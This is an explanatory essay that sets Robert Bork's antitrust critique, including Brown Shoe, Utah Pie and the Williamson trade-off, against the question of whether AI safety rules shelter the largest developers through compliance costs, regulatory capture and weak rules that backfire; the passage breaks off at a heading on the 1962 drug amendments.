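# Robert Bork's critique of antitrust law and whether AI safety rules protect the largest developers

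## Robert Bork's argument that antitrust law protected inefficient firms

Robert Bork (1927–2012) was an American law professor and judge. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), he argued that US antitrust law, which governs monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors, often protected inefficient firms from better rivals and so made consumers pay more. Critics of AI safety rules now make a similar argument, that compliance costs burden small companies most and so protect the largest. The protected firms in Bork's argument were mostly small, while those in the critics' argument are some of the richest in the world, but both arguments claim that a law meant to protect the public ends up protecting some sellers from others.

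In AI, a developer is a company or other group that trains a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and laws usually identify it by the amount of computation used to train it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model.

### Consumer welfare as the only goal

Bork thought that a judge could not decide whether a merger was lawful without first knowing the law's purpose. He argued that antitrust law had a single purpose, which he called consumer welfare. He had laid the groundwork for this view in *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966, reprinted in 2006), a study of the congressional debates over the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust statute. He concluded that Congress wanted judges to consider only whether conduct raises wealth through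 efficiency or lowers it by restricting output.

Lawmakers often mentioned small business in those debates. Bork argued that they saw the interests of small firms and consumers as aligned, and that they intended consumers to prevail wherever those interests conflicted. His best evidence is that Congress was willing to allow a monopoly if the firm had won it by outperforming its rivals. Such a monopoly ruins small rivals as thoroughly as one gained dishonestly, so a Congress that cared about small firms for their own sake would have forbidden both.

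Bork defined consumer welfare in terms of two kinds of efficiency. Productive efficiency means making a given output at the lowest cost. Allocative efficiency means making more of each good as long as buyers value the extra units at more than they cost to make. A monopolist reduces allocative efficiency by restricting output, so some people go without a good even though they would have paid what it cost to make. Bork summarized the whole task of antitrust as improving allocative efficiency without reducing productive efficiency enough to cancel the gain. He counted wealth whether it went to buyers or sellers. In a passage quoted in *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox* (Orbach, 2010), he wrote that consumer welfare is "merely another term for the wealth of the nation".

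Bork judged a firm's efficiency by its success in the market. Good management, access to capital and large plants all help a firm to please its customers, and he saw no point in auditing them one by one. The MIT economist Richard Schmalensee (2007), in *Thoughts on the Chicago Legacy in U.S. Antitrust*, admires much of Bork's book but points out that this measure works only where rivalry is reasonably vigorous. That condition matters for AI rules because a firm can also succeed when a law has driven off its rivals, and such success is not evidence of low costs.

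The book's subtitle, *A Policy at War with Itself*, refers to the conflict between the aims of preserving competition and protecting competitors from rivals who serve customers better.

### The law that Bork attacked

The U.S. Supreme Court had pursued the second aim, which Bork criticized. In *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), it condemned a merger between Brown, a shoe manufacturer that also controlled shops, and Kinney, a chain of shoe stores. The merger gave Brown control of about 7.2% of the country's shoe stores and 2.3% of all outlets that sold shoes. In some towns the combined share was far higher (over 57% of women's shoes in Dodge City, Kansas), but the justices also worried about much smaller shares. They reasoned that if they approved a merger that reached 5% of a city's trade, they might have to approve later ones too.

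Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote, in a line antitrust lawyers still quote, "It is competition, not competitors, which the Act protects." In the next sentence he turned to Congress's wish to protect "viable, small, locally owned businesses", and he went on to accept that "occasional higher costs and prices" might follow. The Supreme Court worried, among other things, that the merged chain could sell its own brands for less than independent shops could.

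In the 1960s, Bork and Ward Bowman, a colleague at Yale, had already written of a "crash" in merger policy, referring mainly to *Brown Shoe*. *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement* (2018) traces the title of the book's ninth chapter to that phrase. Bork belonged to the Chicago School, a group of lawyers and economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, who applied the economics of prices to antitrust. According to Schmalensee, they had two main objections to Warren's reasoning. First, they could find no statement in which Congress acknowledged a trade-off between small firms and consumers, let alone told judges always to favor the small firms. Second, they thought a law that works by deterrence has to be predictable, and no firm can predict how a judge without instructions will weigh two opposed aims. Schmalensee adds that the goal of helping small business can lead to an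 absurd result, because judges should then perhaps encourage giant firms to merge and raise prices, which would make life easier for their competitors.

Warren also objected that Brown would push its shoes into Kinney's stores and so shut out other manufacturers. Schmalensee replies that these rivals would lose some sales at Kinney, but Brown would have that many fewer shoes to sell to other shops, which would then have to buy from the rivals. The quantity in dispute was around 1% of American shoe output.

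Five years later the Supreme Court stopped Procter & Gamble from buying Clorox, the leading maker of liquid bleach, partly because the purchase would have made Clorox more efficient. Justice William Douglas wrote, "Possible economies cannot be used as a defense to illegality." Bork drew most of his material from rulings like this.

The law professor Christopher Leslie, in *Antitrust made (too) simple*, thinks that Bork exaggerated how strict the law was in 1978. Bork wrote that vertical mergers, those between a supplier and its customer, were "all but completely illegal". Leslie cites a count showing that the federal agencies challenged 27 vertical mergers between 1960 and 1970, but only two purely vertical ones in the 1970s. Bork did most of the work for the book in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which probably explains part of the gap.

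### Utah Pie

Utah Pie was a Salt Lake City bakery with eighteen employees, nine of them members of the family that controlled it. In late 1957 it started selling frozen pies at lower prices than three large companies already in the market, Pet Milk, Carnation and Continental Baking. They responded by cutting their prices. Utah Pie charged $4.15 a dozen near the start of 1958 and $2.75 when it sued all three in September 1961. These prices come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Utah Pie Co. v. Continental Baking Co.* (1967).

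| Year | Whole market (dozens) | Utah Pie (dozens) | Utah Pie's share | Pet Milk's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 57,060 | 37,970 | 66.5% | 16.4% |
| 1959 | 111,729 | 38,372 | 34.3% | 35.5% |
| 1960 | 184,569 | 83,894 | 45.5% | 27.9% |
| 1961 | 226,908 | 102,690 | 45.3% | 29.4% |

The bakery's market share fell by about a third, but the number of pies it sold rose to 2.7 times the 1958 figure. It lost money in 1957 and made a profit every year after that, while its customers came to pay a third less for a pie.

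Utah Pie sued under the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which bars a seller from charging different buyers different prices for like goods where the effect may be to injure competition. All three rivals had at times charged less in Salt Lake City than in places nearer their own plants. A jury found for Utah Pie on this claim, but the appeals court overturned the verdict because it found no evidence of probable injury to competition. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that a jury could find the injury in, among other things, a "drastically declining price structure". It left the rivals' final liability unsettled and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide their other grounds of appeal. The appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, recounts this history in *Continental Baking Company v. Utah Pie Company*.

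Bork's verdict was that the three companies were "convicted not of injuring competition but, quite simply, of competing". Justice Potter Stewart had said much the same in his dissent. In 1958 one firm held two thirds of the market. By 1961 it faced a strong second seller and two more of some size, and prices were far lower. It is hard to see this as a loss of competition. The ruling also discouraged national companies from challenging local leaders. A national company will usually start such a challenge by cutting its price in the leader's town. If that exposes it to triple damages, it can either cut its price everywhere, which is expensive, or leave the local leader alone.

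The Supreme Court had some grounds for ruling in Utah Pie's favor. Continental's price of $2.85 in June 1961 did not cover its direct cost plus a share of overhead. Carnation admitted that one of its price cuts took it well below cost, and Pet had sent an industrial spy into the Utah Pie plant. A rich company can lose money in one city until the local firm gives up, and then raise its prices. The wording of the statute also helped Utah Pie, because it refers to injury to competition "with any person", which sounds much like protecting a competitor.

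Bork agreed that deliberate predation was wrong, but he doubted that price cuts were a sensible way to do it, because the predator takes certain losses now in exchange for profits that will last only until new sellers arrive. His doubt looks right on these facts, because three companies were cutting prices at once and each would have had to share any later profits with the other two. The majority also noted that the small remaining sellers sold 18,565 dozen pies in 1961, down from 23,473 dozen the year before. But the suit covered only the first eight months of 1961, and if the sales figures stop there too, the small sellers' monthly sales rose.

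Nobody established that Utah Pie was less efficient than its rivals. It had a plant in the city, while Pet paid 30 to 35 cents a dozen to ship pies from California, and for most of the period Utah Pie's prices were the lowest in town. Bork still objected because the law sheltered a competitor from competition. Similarly, evidence that an AI safety rule shelters the largest developers would not show that they are less efficient than the firms it keeps out.

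### What Bork would forbid and what he would allow

Bork wanted to keep part of antitrust law. He would forbid price fixing between rivals, very large mergers between direct competitors, and deliberate predation. On predation, he worried less about low prices than about firms that misuse government processes to block a rival.

Bork's position on mergers was more permissive than *Brown Shoe*. According to the economist William James Adams, he leaned towards allowing any merger that left the new firm with less than 60% of a well-defined market, but settled on a stricter rule. Under that rule, a merger would be presumptively lawful if other firms in the industry could make mergers of similar size and still leave three significant companies. He would never bar vertical mergers, or conglomerate mergers between firms in unrelated lines of business.

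Bork would also permit several business practices that the courts of his day regarded with suspicion. These included tying, in which a firm sells one product only to customers who take another; exclusive dealing; and resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets the price that shops must charge. He also included price "discrimination" and "predatory" price cutting, and the quotation marks are his.

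Resale price maintenance shows the reasoning behind the list most clearly. A manufacturer that stops shops from discounting its product gains nothing from their higher margins unless the shops do something in return, such as demonstrating the product or keeping trained staff. So although the restriction seems to hurt the manufacturer's own customers, the most likely reason for it is that it helps sell the product, provided the manufacturer has no power to restrict the output of the whole market. Bork applied this argument very widely.

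Schmalensee thinks Bork applied his argument too widely. Bork showed that practices such as tying and exclusive dealing could be good for competition in some cases and concluded that they never did harm, which does not follow. Later economists used game theory to find conditions under which these practices do shut rivals out. The economist Harold Demsetz, reviewing *The Antitrust Paradox*, objected that Bork had not gone far enough. He thought Bork's evidence was so damning that it called for ending antitrust law rather than reforming it.

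### Williamson's trade-off

Many mergers both cut costs and raise prices, so Bork needed a way to weigh one effect against the other. He took it from a 1968 article by the economist Oliver Williamson.

Suppose a good costs 10 to make and sells for 10, and buyers take 100 units. Two of the firms that make it merge, the price rises to 11, and sales fall to 90. The buyers who drop out valued the good at between 10 and 11. If demand falls in a straight line, they valued it on average at 0.50 more than it cost to make, so the ten missing sales are a loss of 10 × 0.50 = 5. The remaining buyers pay 1 more for each of 90 units, an extra 90 in total. The merged firm receives all of it, so the 90 cancels out when both sides are counted.

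If the merger also reduces costs, the firm has to save 5 ÷ 90, or about 0.056, on each of the 90 units to offset the loss of 5. That is just over half a percent of the original cost. If it saves more, total wealth rises and the merger passes. The buyers are still 95 worse off, because they pay 90 more for what they buy and lose the 5 on what they no longer buy.

The required saving is so small partly because the example starts with price equal to cost. If the good had cost 9 to make and already sold for 10, each lost sale would have destroyed 1.50 of value on average, for a total of 15. The firm would then have to save about 0.167 a unit, which is three times as much but still under 2% of cost. Such mergers may also be uncommon, because a firm that cuts its output spreads its fixed costs over fewer units, which tends to raise its cost per unit.

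Bork accepted the logic but did not want judges making the calculation. He thought that nobody could reliably measure the savings in a particular case, and he preferred loose limits on market share and a presumption that mergers improve efficiency. He lost on this point when the 1997 federal merger guidelines committed the agencies to weighing the efficiencies of each merger, which Schmalensee counts as partly a defeat for the Chicago school.

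The long dispute over Bork's standard centers on the buyers' missing 95. Orbach explains that in ordinary economics, consumer welfare means the benefit buyers get from what they buy. Bork's version includes the sellers' profits, so a merger can raise "consumer welfare" while every consumer pays more. Orbach thinks Bork misunderstood the economics and the courts then adopted his phrase without examining it. Another law professor, Daniel Crane, wrote in 2014 that Bork's standard was economic efficiency disguised as consumer welfare.

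Bork also had defenders on this point. Charles Rule, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Reagan, told a federal commission in 2005 that consumer welfare and total welfare were the same concept. Schmalensee accepts that they differ and thinks there is a good theoretical case for counting everyone's welfare, but he suspects that the choice between them rarely decides a real case.

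Kirkwood and Lande (2008), in *The Chicago School's Foundation is Flawed*, dispute Bork's account of what Congress wanted in 1890. They agree that lawmakers were preoccupied with high prices, but disagree about why. Speakers in the debates called those prices "robbery" and "extortion". Those words express anger at having money taken, and it would be odd to read them as regret over lost output. Kirkwood and Lande add that the trusts were among the most efficient organizations of the time, so a Congress that cared only about efficiency would have had little reason to go after them. Their account of the motive is more natural than Bork's, but his point about monopolies won by skill still holds, because Congress left those monopolies alone even when they charged high prices.

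The courts adopted Bork's phrase but not his calculation. As of 2008, Kirkwood and Lande had found no American court that allowed a merger likely to raise prices because it made the economy more efficient. Judges required the merging firms to show that buyers would receive enough of the savings to be no worse off, a test that the merger in the example would fail.

What counts as a loss from an AI safety rule depends on which standard is used. If a rule lets the largest developers charge more, the courts' standard counts the higher price as harm to customers, while Bork's treats it as a transfer because the developers gain what the customers lose. A critic who applies Bork's standard strictly has to show that the rule prevented products from being made or shifted work from a lower-cost firm to a higher-cost one.

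### The cost of stepping in

Even with the right goal, a court can decide a case wrongly, and antitrust cases are expensive to resolve. The standard example is the government's suit against IBM. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolizing the market for general-purpose computers, and dropped the case as without merit in January 1982. The trial alone ran for about six years. By the time the case ended, IBM was selling a personal computer, a product that hardly existed when it began. The suit may still have done some good. In 1969 IBM began to price its software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies an opening, and some historians partly credit the lawsuit for the change.

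Wrongful convictions do damage beyond the firm that loses, because other firms read the decisions and adjust. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand faulted Alcoa, the country's dominant aluminum producer, for repeatedly building capacity ahead of demand. A large firm that takes such a ruling seriously will build less. Schmalensee remarks that if Alcoa had been slower and less well organized, its customers would have been worse off but it might have won in court.

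In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who became a federal judge the next year, turned this worry into a general argument in *The Limits of Antitrust*. He reasoned that when courts mistakenly allow a harmful practice, the resulting monopoly profits tend to attract new competitors, who bring prices back down. Competition can't correct a ruling that mistakenly condemns a useful practice, because the ruling binds every firm that might have used it until a higher court or Congress changes it. He concluded that a court in doubt should lean towards allowing the practice.

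The history of the Supreme Court's precedents gives this mixed support. In 1967 the Court made some exclusive sales territories illegal regardless of their effects, and it overruled that decision fairly quickly, in 1977. Its rule against resale price maintenance lasted 96 years, from 1911 to 2007. In the spring of 2007, Schmalensee thought the justices were unlikely to give up the rule, but they did so that June.

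The claim about monopoly is the weaker half of the argument. High profits attract entrants only where entrants can get in. If patents, scale or a legal requirement keep them out, high prices can last as long as a bad precedent. A safety rule that raised the cost of entry would therefore add an expense and also weaken the correction Easterbrook was counting on.

Eleanor Fox, a law professor at New York University, made a related objection to Bork's followers in *The Efficiency Paradox* (2008). She argued that if judges presume that whatever a dominant firm does is efficient, they will allow conduct that keeps better entrants out, and so protect inefficiency. Her concern that the law would shelter incumbents is much closer to that of the critics of AI rules than Bork's fear that it would shelter weak firms from strong ones.

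### Bork's influence, and what his standard leaves out

The Supreme Court adopted Bork's language almost at once, quoting his description of the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription" in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979). Orbach lists decisions in the 1980s that did the same. Leslie, a critic of Bork, quotes the antitrust scholar William Kovacic's judgment that no scholarly work since 1890 had done more to steer antitrust policy than Bork's. Leslie thinks it was influential because its account of complicated matters was simple enough for judges to use.

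Liberal justices also contributed to the turn. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, points to two opinions. In the *Brunswick* case, decided in 1977, the year before Bork's book came out, Thurgood Marshall rejected a claim from a firm that complained about having to face a stronger competitor. William Brennan later applied the same reasoning to a company that feared a merged rival's lower prices.

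Most of the questions in *Brown Shoe* and *Utah Pie* are now settled. Schmalensee called *Utah Pie* "something of a curious antique" in 2007. He thought even Bork's extreme proposals did some good, because they forced opponents to find economic reasons for their positions. He also credited those who resisted the proposals, since the most extreme ones would have been costly.

In a hostile early review, *Robert Bork, The Antitrust Paradox*, Brietzke (1979) objected that people consume a good deal that they never chose to buy, including "dirty air and water". Economists call such effects externalities. The harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price leaves it out. Bork's calculation omits this harm too, since the 5, the 90 and the 95 in the example above cover only people inside the market.

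This gap is tolerable in antitrust. Schmalensee observes that governments have other instruments for their other goals, so antitrust law does not need to address river pollution, for example. But a safety rule is one of those other instruments. If a rule made frontier models more expensive and also prevented a serious accident, Bork's accounting would include only the higher cost.

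## How a safety rule could protect the largest AI developers

The argument that safety rules protect the largest AI developers fits Bork's chapter on predation through governmental processes better than it fits *Brown Shoe* or *Utah Pie*. Bork used that term for a firm's use of public agencies and courts to hold back a rival. The two cases are poor models because the largest AI developers are neither small nor obviously inefficient.

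### Predation through governmental processes

According to Brietzke, the chapter covers sham lawsuits, sharp lobbying practices and attempts to sway local zoning boards, among other tactics. Bork noted how many regulatory and licensing bodies had appeared at every level of government. He thought they offered "almost limitless possibilities for abuse". *Clarifying the State Action and Noerr Exemptions* (Muris, 2004) quotes that line with approval. Muris was then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

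*The Economics of Sham Litigation* (Klein 1989), a staff report to the FTC, explains why these tactics are cheap. Suppose a firm needs a license to enter a market. A firm already in that market can file an objection at little cost, even if it expects to lose. The applicant has to pay for evidence and lawyers to justify its entry, and it can't sell anything until the agency decides. Other firms considering applying see the delay and may give up. A price war is much more expensive for the established firm, because it usually sells more than its rival and so loses more money while prices are low.

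In *California Motor Transport* (1972), a group of trucking companies accused competitors of opposing their applications for operating rights regardless of merit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this would violate antitrust law if the accusers could prove it. But a firm does not violate antitrust law by sincerely asking for a law that would hurt its rivals. The FTC's *Enforcement Perspectives on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* (2006) traces this protection to a 1961 case in which railroads had campaigned for laws damaging to truckers. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads because antitrust law does not prohibit efforts to influence legislation, whatever their motive. An AI developer that openly lobbies for strict rules in order to burden its competitors would have the same defense.

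The protection is weaker for a firm that misleads a regulator. The FTC accused the oil company Unocal of telling California's air regulator that its research on cleaner gasoline was in the public domain while it was seeking patents on that research. The regulator then adopted a fuel standard that refiners could hardly meet without using Unocal's technology. The FTC estimated that Unocal's royalties could have cost drivers over $500 million a year, and Unocal agreed in a settlement not to enforce the patents. AI regulators also depend on companies for technical knowledge, so a developer could steer a standard towards methods it already uses.

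Bork suspected that this kind of predation was common and expensive for consumers, but the evidence is thin. Klein collected 117 antitrust countersuits from 1972 to 1985 in which one firm accused another of sham litigation. That was fewer than legal commentators had suggested, and his data contained little information about how much money was at stake. More than half of the countersuits that lacked the economic conditions for predation still survived a motion to dismiss, so some of the accusations may themselves have been a way to harass a competitor.

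### Compliance costs and firm size

A safety rule can favor large firms even if nobody abuses it. Suppose every developer must spend $2 million a year on staff, testing and reports to comply with a rule. This expense is a heavier burden on a small firm, so a lawmaker might exempt all firms with sales below $500 million.

| Yearly sales | Cost as a share of sales, no exemption | Cost as a share of sales, with exemption |
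| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption spares new firms the cost of the rule, but they have to pay it once they grow past the line. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 10 cents on each dollar of sales. Just below the line of $500 million in sales, it earns about $50 million. Once it crosses, the rule costs it $2 million a year, so it needs sales of $520 million to earn the same amount. A firm that expects to double in size will hardly notice, but one that expects to stay near the line has a reason to limit its growth or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. If the rule cost $50 million a year instead, it would equal the firm's entire profit at the line. The effect of an exemption therefore depends on how large the cost is for the smallest firm that has to pay it.

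The example also assumes the cost is the same for every developer. If developers had to test each new model, a company that releases ten models a year would pay more than a company that releases one. If they had to review each customer, the cost would rise roughly in line with sales, and larger developers would lose most of their advantage.

Fixed costs affect prices only indirectly. If a company already charges its most profitable price, a $2 million increase in its yearly legal bill gives it no reason to change that price. Customers pay more only if the cost keeps a competitor out of the market or drives one out, so evidence that a rule is expensive for small firms is not enough to show that it has harmed customers.

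Waiting for approval can cost a developer more than compliance does. A startup that spends $5 million a month and has a single product would spend $30 million with no revenue if it had to wait six months for permission to sell. A large developer under the same rule could keep selling its older models while it waited. Delay also matters more when products age quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. At that pace, a new model could lose much of its advantage while an agency reviewed it.

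The effect of legal liability is harder to predict. A rich company can pay for insurance and a long lawsuit, which gives it an advantage over a small one. But it also has more to lose. A startup with $10 million in assets can't pay a $1 billion judgment, so liability beyond the first $10 million does little to deter it.

Vague rules tend to favor large firms, because even a company that turns out to be exempt may have to pay lawyers to find out. Klein cites a 1982 study in which legal expenses fell as a share of sales as firms grew.

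### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent might welcome a rule that costs it money. The economist Steven Salop raised this possibility in 1981 and formalized it with David Scheffman in 1983, in a theory known as raising rivals' costs. According to Klein, a firm can gain from an expense imposed on the whole market if its competitors bear enough of it.

Suppose many small firms make a product for 10 each and competition keeps the price at 10. One large firm makes it for 9 and sells 100 units, for a profit of 100. A new rule adds 1 to the small firms' unit cost and 0.20 to the large firm's. The price rises to 11. The large firm now earns 1.80 on each unit, so even if its sales fall to 90, its profit rises to 162. The rule would make it worse off only if it lost more than 44 of its 100 sales.

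This strategy avoids the problem that made Bork doubt predatory pricing. The large firm doesn't have to take losses now and hope to recover them later, because its costs and the price go up together. But it needs some barrier that stops other firms from copying its low-cost methods. In Klein's example, a firm with a lot of machinery supports a higher minimum wage because its competitors employ more people.

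Edward Snyder and Thomas Kauper, who surveyed private antitrust cases from 1973 to 1983, were generally critical of the theory. *Controlling the Competitor Plaintiff in Antitrust Litigation*, a response to their work, praises them for asking what courts could administer. It's easy to describe how a rule might help a large firm, but testing that account requires knowing how the rule changed costs for both large and small firms, and AI developers rarely publish such figures.

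The price increase in the example also depends on small firms selling the same product as the large one. If a safety rule applies only to frontier models and every company that makes them is huge, their costs may rise by similar amounts, giving none much advantage over the others.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain millions of dollars will organize and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. Most commentators on AI have in mind a version of his theory in which incumbents ask for strict requirements, such as licenses, because these keep new firms out.

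Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such firms do better with respectable allies. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could vote for the ban and mention only the Baptists. In AI, people who fear serious accidents could be the Baptists and the largest developers the bootleggers. But we can't tell from the bootleggers' profits whether the ban did any good, or from a large developer's support whether a safety rule would.

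*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studies what regulatory capture looks like in American AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes both badly designed rules that no company asked for and good rules that companies lobbied for.

They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They gave each expert a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

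| Form of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That reason no longer holds. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, because the $2 million in the example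 above would add 0.2% to that cost. But it applies only to companies that train their own frontier models, and a broader rule would also affect smaller firms that adapt models made by others.

One former congressional staffer gave a more plausible account, in which a large company asks lawmakers to turn its existing practices into law. This would cost the company almost nothing and force competitors to catch up. But Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private, which is hard to explain if they expect the rules to protect them.

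The study records informed opinion from early 2024. Its sample was small and not random, and the experts were discussing a time before anyone in the United States or Europe was enforcing rules on general-purpose models. Most of them did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the companies that make them would often benefit from fewer rules.

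Abiri, a law professor, thinks the main danger is weak regulation. He argues that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and use the fear of losing a race with China to get that freedom. He cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The review is some evidence against the more alarming predictions about AI rules, but a rule can have a small effect on an industry overall and still be very hard on its smallest companies.

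### Harm to people outside the market

A safety rule has costs, but it may also benefit outsiders, such as patients who would suffer if someone used a model to attack their hospital's computers. Bork's measure leaves out this benefit. The model's price also leaves out the harm to outsiders, so it is too low, and people use the model more than they would if they had to pay for all of its effects.

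The good in Williamson's trade-off cost 10 to make and sold for 10, with sales of 100 units. Suppose each unit also causes 2 in harm to outsiders, or 200 in total. A safety rule adds 1 to the cost of each unit and eliminates the harm. The price rises to 11 and sales fall to 90.

The buyers lose 95, as they did after the merger. In the merger, 90 of that went to the seller as profit. Here the seller spends the 90 on safety work, so it is a real cost, and the loss by Bork's measure would be 95. But outsiders gain 200, so society gains 105. The rule breaks even if each unit originally did 0.95 of harm. If each unit did only 0.50 of harm, the rule prevents 50 of harm at a cost of 95 and should not exist.

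Even a rule that makes nothing safer can help in this situation, because people buy less. If a tax of 1 per unit cut sales from 100 to 90, buyers and the government together would lose 5, but outsiders would suffer 20 less harm. This is a crude way to reduce harm, since it discourages safe uses along with dangerous ones.

Counting harm to outsiders can also change which firm is more efficient. Suppose one developer makes a model for 10, does no safety work and causes 2 in harm, while another spends 11 and causes none. The first wins the customers, so it is more efficient by Bork's test of success in the market. But its model costs society 12, while its competitor's costs 11. A rule that drives the first developer out of business therefore protects the firm with the lower total cost. Bork's own definition of productive efficiency supports this conclusion if the resources that outsiders lose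 count as part of the cost. His complaint would still apply to a rule that required paperwork with no effect on safety.

Brietzke's list of things that people consume without choosing them includes "Pintos with a hidden death wish", a reference to a Ford car with a dangerous fuel tank. People who bought Pintos could choose a different car once they learned of the danger. But better information for customers does not protect outsiders, because they are not the ones deciding whether to buy.

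In AI, nobody knows the size of the harm. Suppose that ten developers each spend $2 million a year on a rule meant to prevent an accident that would cost $100 billion. Leaving aside any effect on competition, the rule pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 5,000. That reduction seems small, but there is no reliable way to tell whether a rule has achieved it.

### When a safety rule makes products less safe

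People who say that a safety rule would "backfire" can mean that it would reduce competition or reduce safety, and a rule might do both. Muris describes a Connecticut proposal to require companies that only sold replacement contact lenses to hold an optician's license. FTC staff objected that the requirement would raise prices without improving health, and that it might harm people's eyes because customers would replace expensive lenses less often than their doctors advised.

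Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show how AI rules could reduce safety in a different way. Their model has two players. A general-purpose developer builds an AI system, and a specialist, such as a company that serves hospitals, adapts it and brings it to market. The players move in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
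2. The developer chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety.
3. The specialist adds to either or both.
4. They divide the revenue, which is higher for a better and safer product.

Either player can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

In one of their examples, each player receives half of the revenue, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and a player's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rule, each player adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety would cost the player more than its half of the added revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.5.

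Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist must provide all 0.4 itself or leave the market. The developer's half of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend, so its profit rises even though the product becomes less safe than it was before the rule.

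| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 for the developer and 0.6 for the specialist | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In this example, a rule that covers only the specialist reduces safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A stricter minimum improves safety, but the specialist pays for all of the improvement. When the rule covers both players, the product is safer and both earn more than with no rule, because each wanted the other to invest more but could not trust it to do so until the rule required it.

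Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for specialists will backfire whenever costs take this general form and both players would invest in safety and performance without a rule. In their model, a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires.

Their result suggests another way a rule could favor the largest developers. The weak rule in the table raises the developer's profit slightly and takes away most of what the specialist earned from safety. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited, as an example of capture, removing requirements for developers of general-purpose models while keeping them for the companies that deploy those models. Critics who want to protect small firms should object to that as strongly as to licenses.

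*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) finds no such effect. In its model, one developer supplies several competing companies. The developer first invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies then invest in safety themselves before deciding how much to produce. Accidents cost the companies money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer, though each addition helps less than the last.

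In Tsoy's model, the companies may invest less if the developer invests more, but their total investment never falls. A minimum standard for the companies doesn't lead the developer to cut back. The order of moves probably explains much of the difference between this model and Laufer and colleagues' model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the players agree on how to divide the revenue before they invest, so the developer can leave the work to the specialist and keep its share. In Tsoy's, the fee is set after the developer invests, and companies will pay less for an AI model that they have to make safe themselves.

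Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the companies. If Tsoy is right about competition, a rule that left fewer companies in the market could weaken one of their reasons to invest in safety. The effect isn't uniform, because competition also lowers profits, which leaves each company with less to gain from the investment.

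Neither model can show whether safety rules protect the largest developers from new ones, since each includes only one developer and allows no others to enter. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for many rules on frontier models. In both models, firms invest in safety because it is profitable. They have no such incentive to prevent harm to outsiders unless the law makes them pay for it.

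### Four questions to ask of a rule

To decide whether Bork's criticism applies to a particular safety rule, one has to answer four questions:

1. **Who bears the cost?** The answer should include delay and legal risk as well as direct spending, and should compare the cost with each firm's size. It also matters whether a firm has to pay on entering the market or only after it has grown.
2. **Did competition fall?** Useful evidence would be fewer new firms, higher prices or fewer products than there would have been without the rule. A larger market share for the biggest firms is weaker evidence, because they may have won it with better products.
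3. **Were the protected firms less efficient than the ones that the rule kept out?** The comparison has to include harm to outsiders. Otherwise a firm that skips safety work will look efficient.
4. **Did the harm that the rule prevented outweigh the loss?** A rule can reduce competition and still be worth having. It can also leave competition untouched and be a waste of money because it prevents nothing.

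## Drug approval and cement plants: two older rules that raised the cost of entry

Economists have measured how two American laws, one on medicines and one on air pollution, affected competition. Since 1962 a drug company has had to prove that a new medicine works before selling it, and some people want governments to approve AI models in a similar way. Since 1990 a company that wants to open a cement plant has had to pay for extra environmental reviews. Both laws made entry more expensive, and in both cases there is evidence that large incumbents benefited overall.

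### What the 1962 drug amendments required

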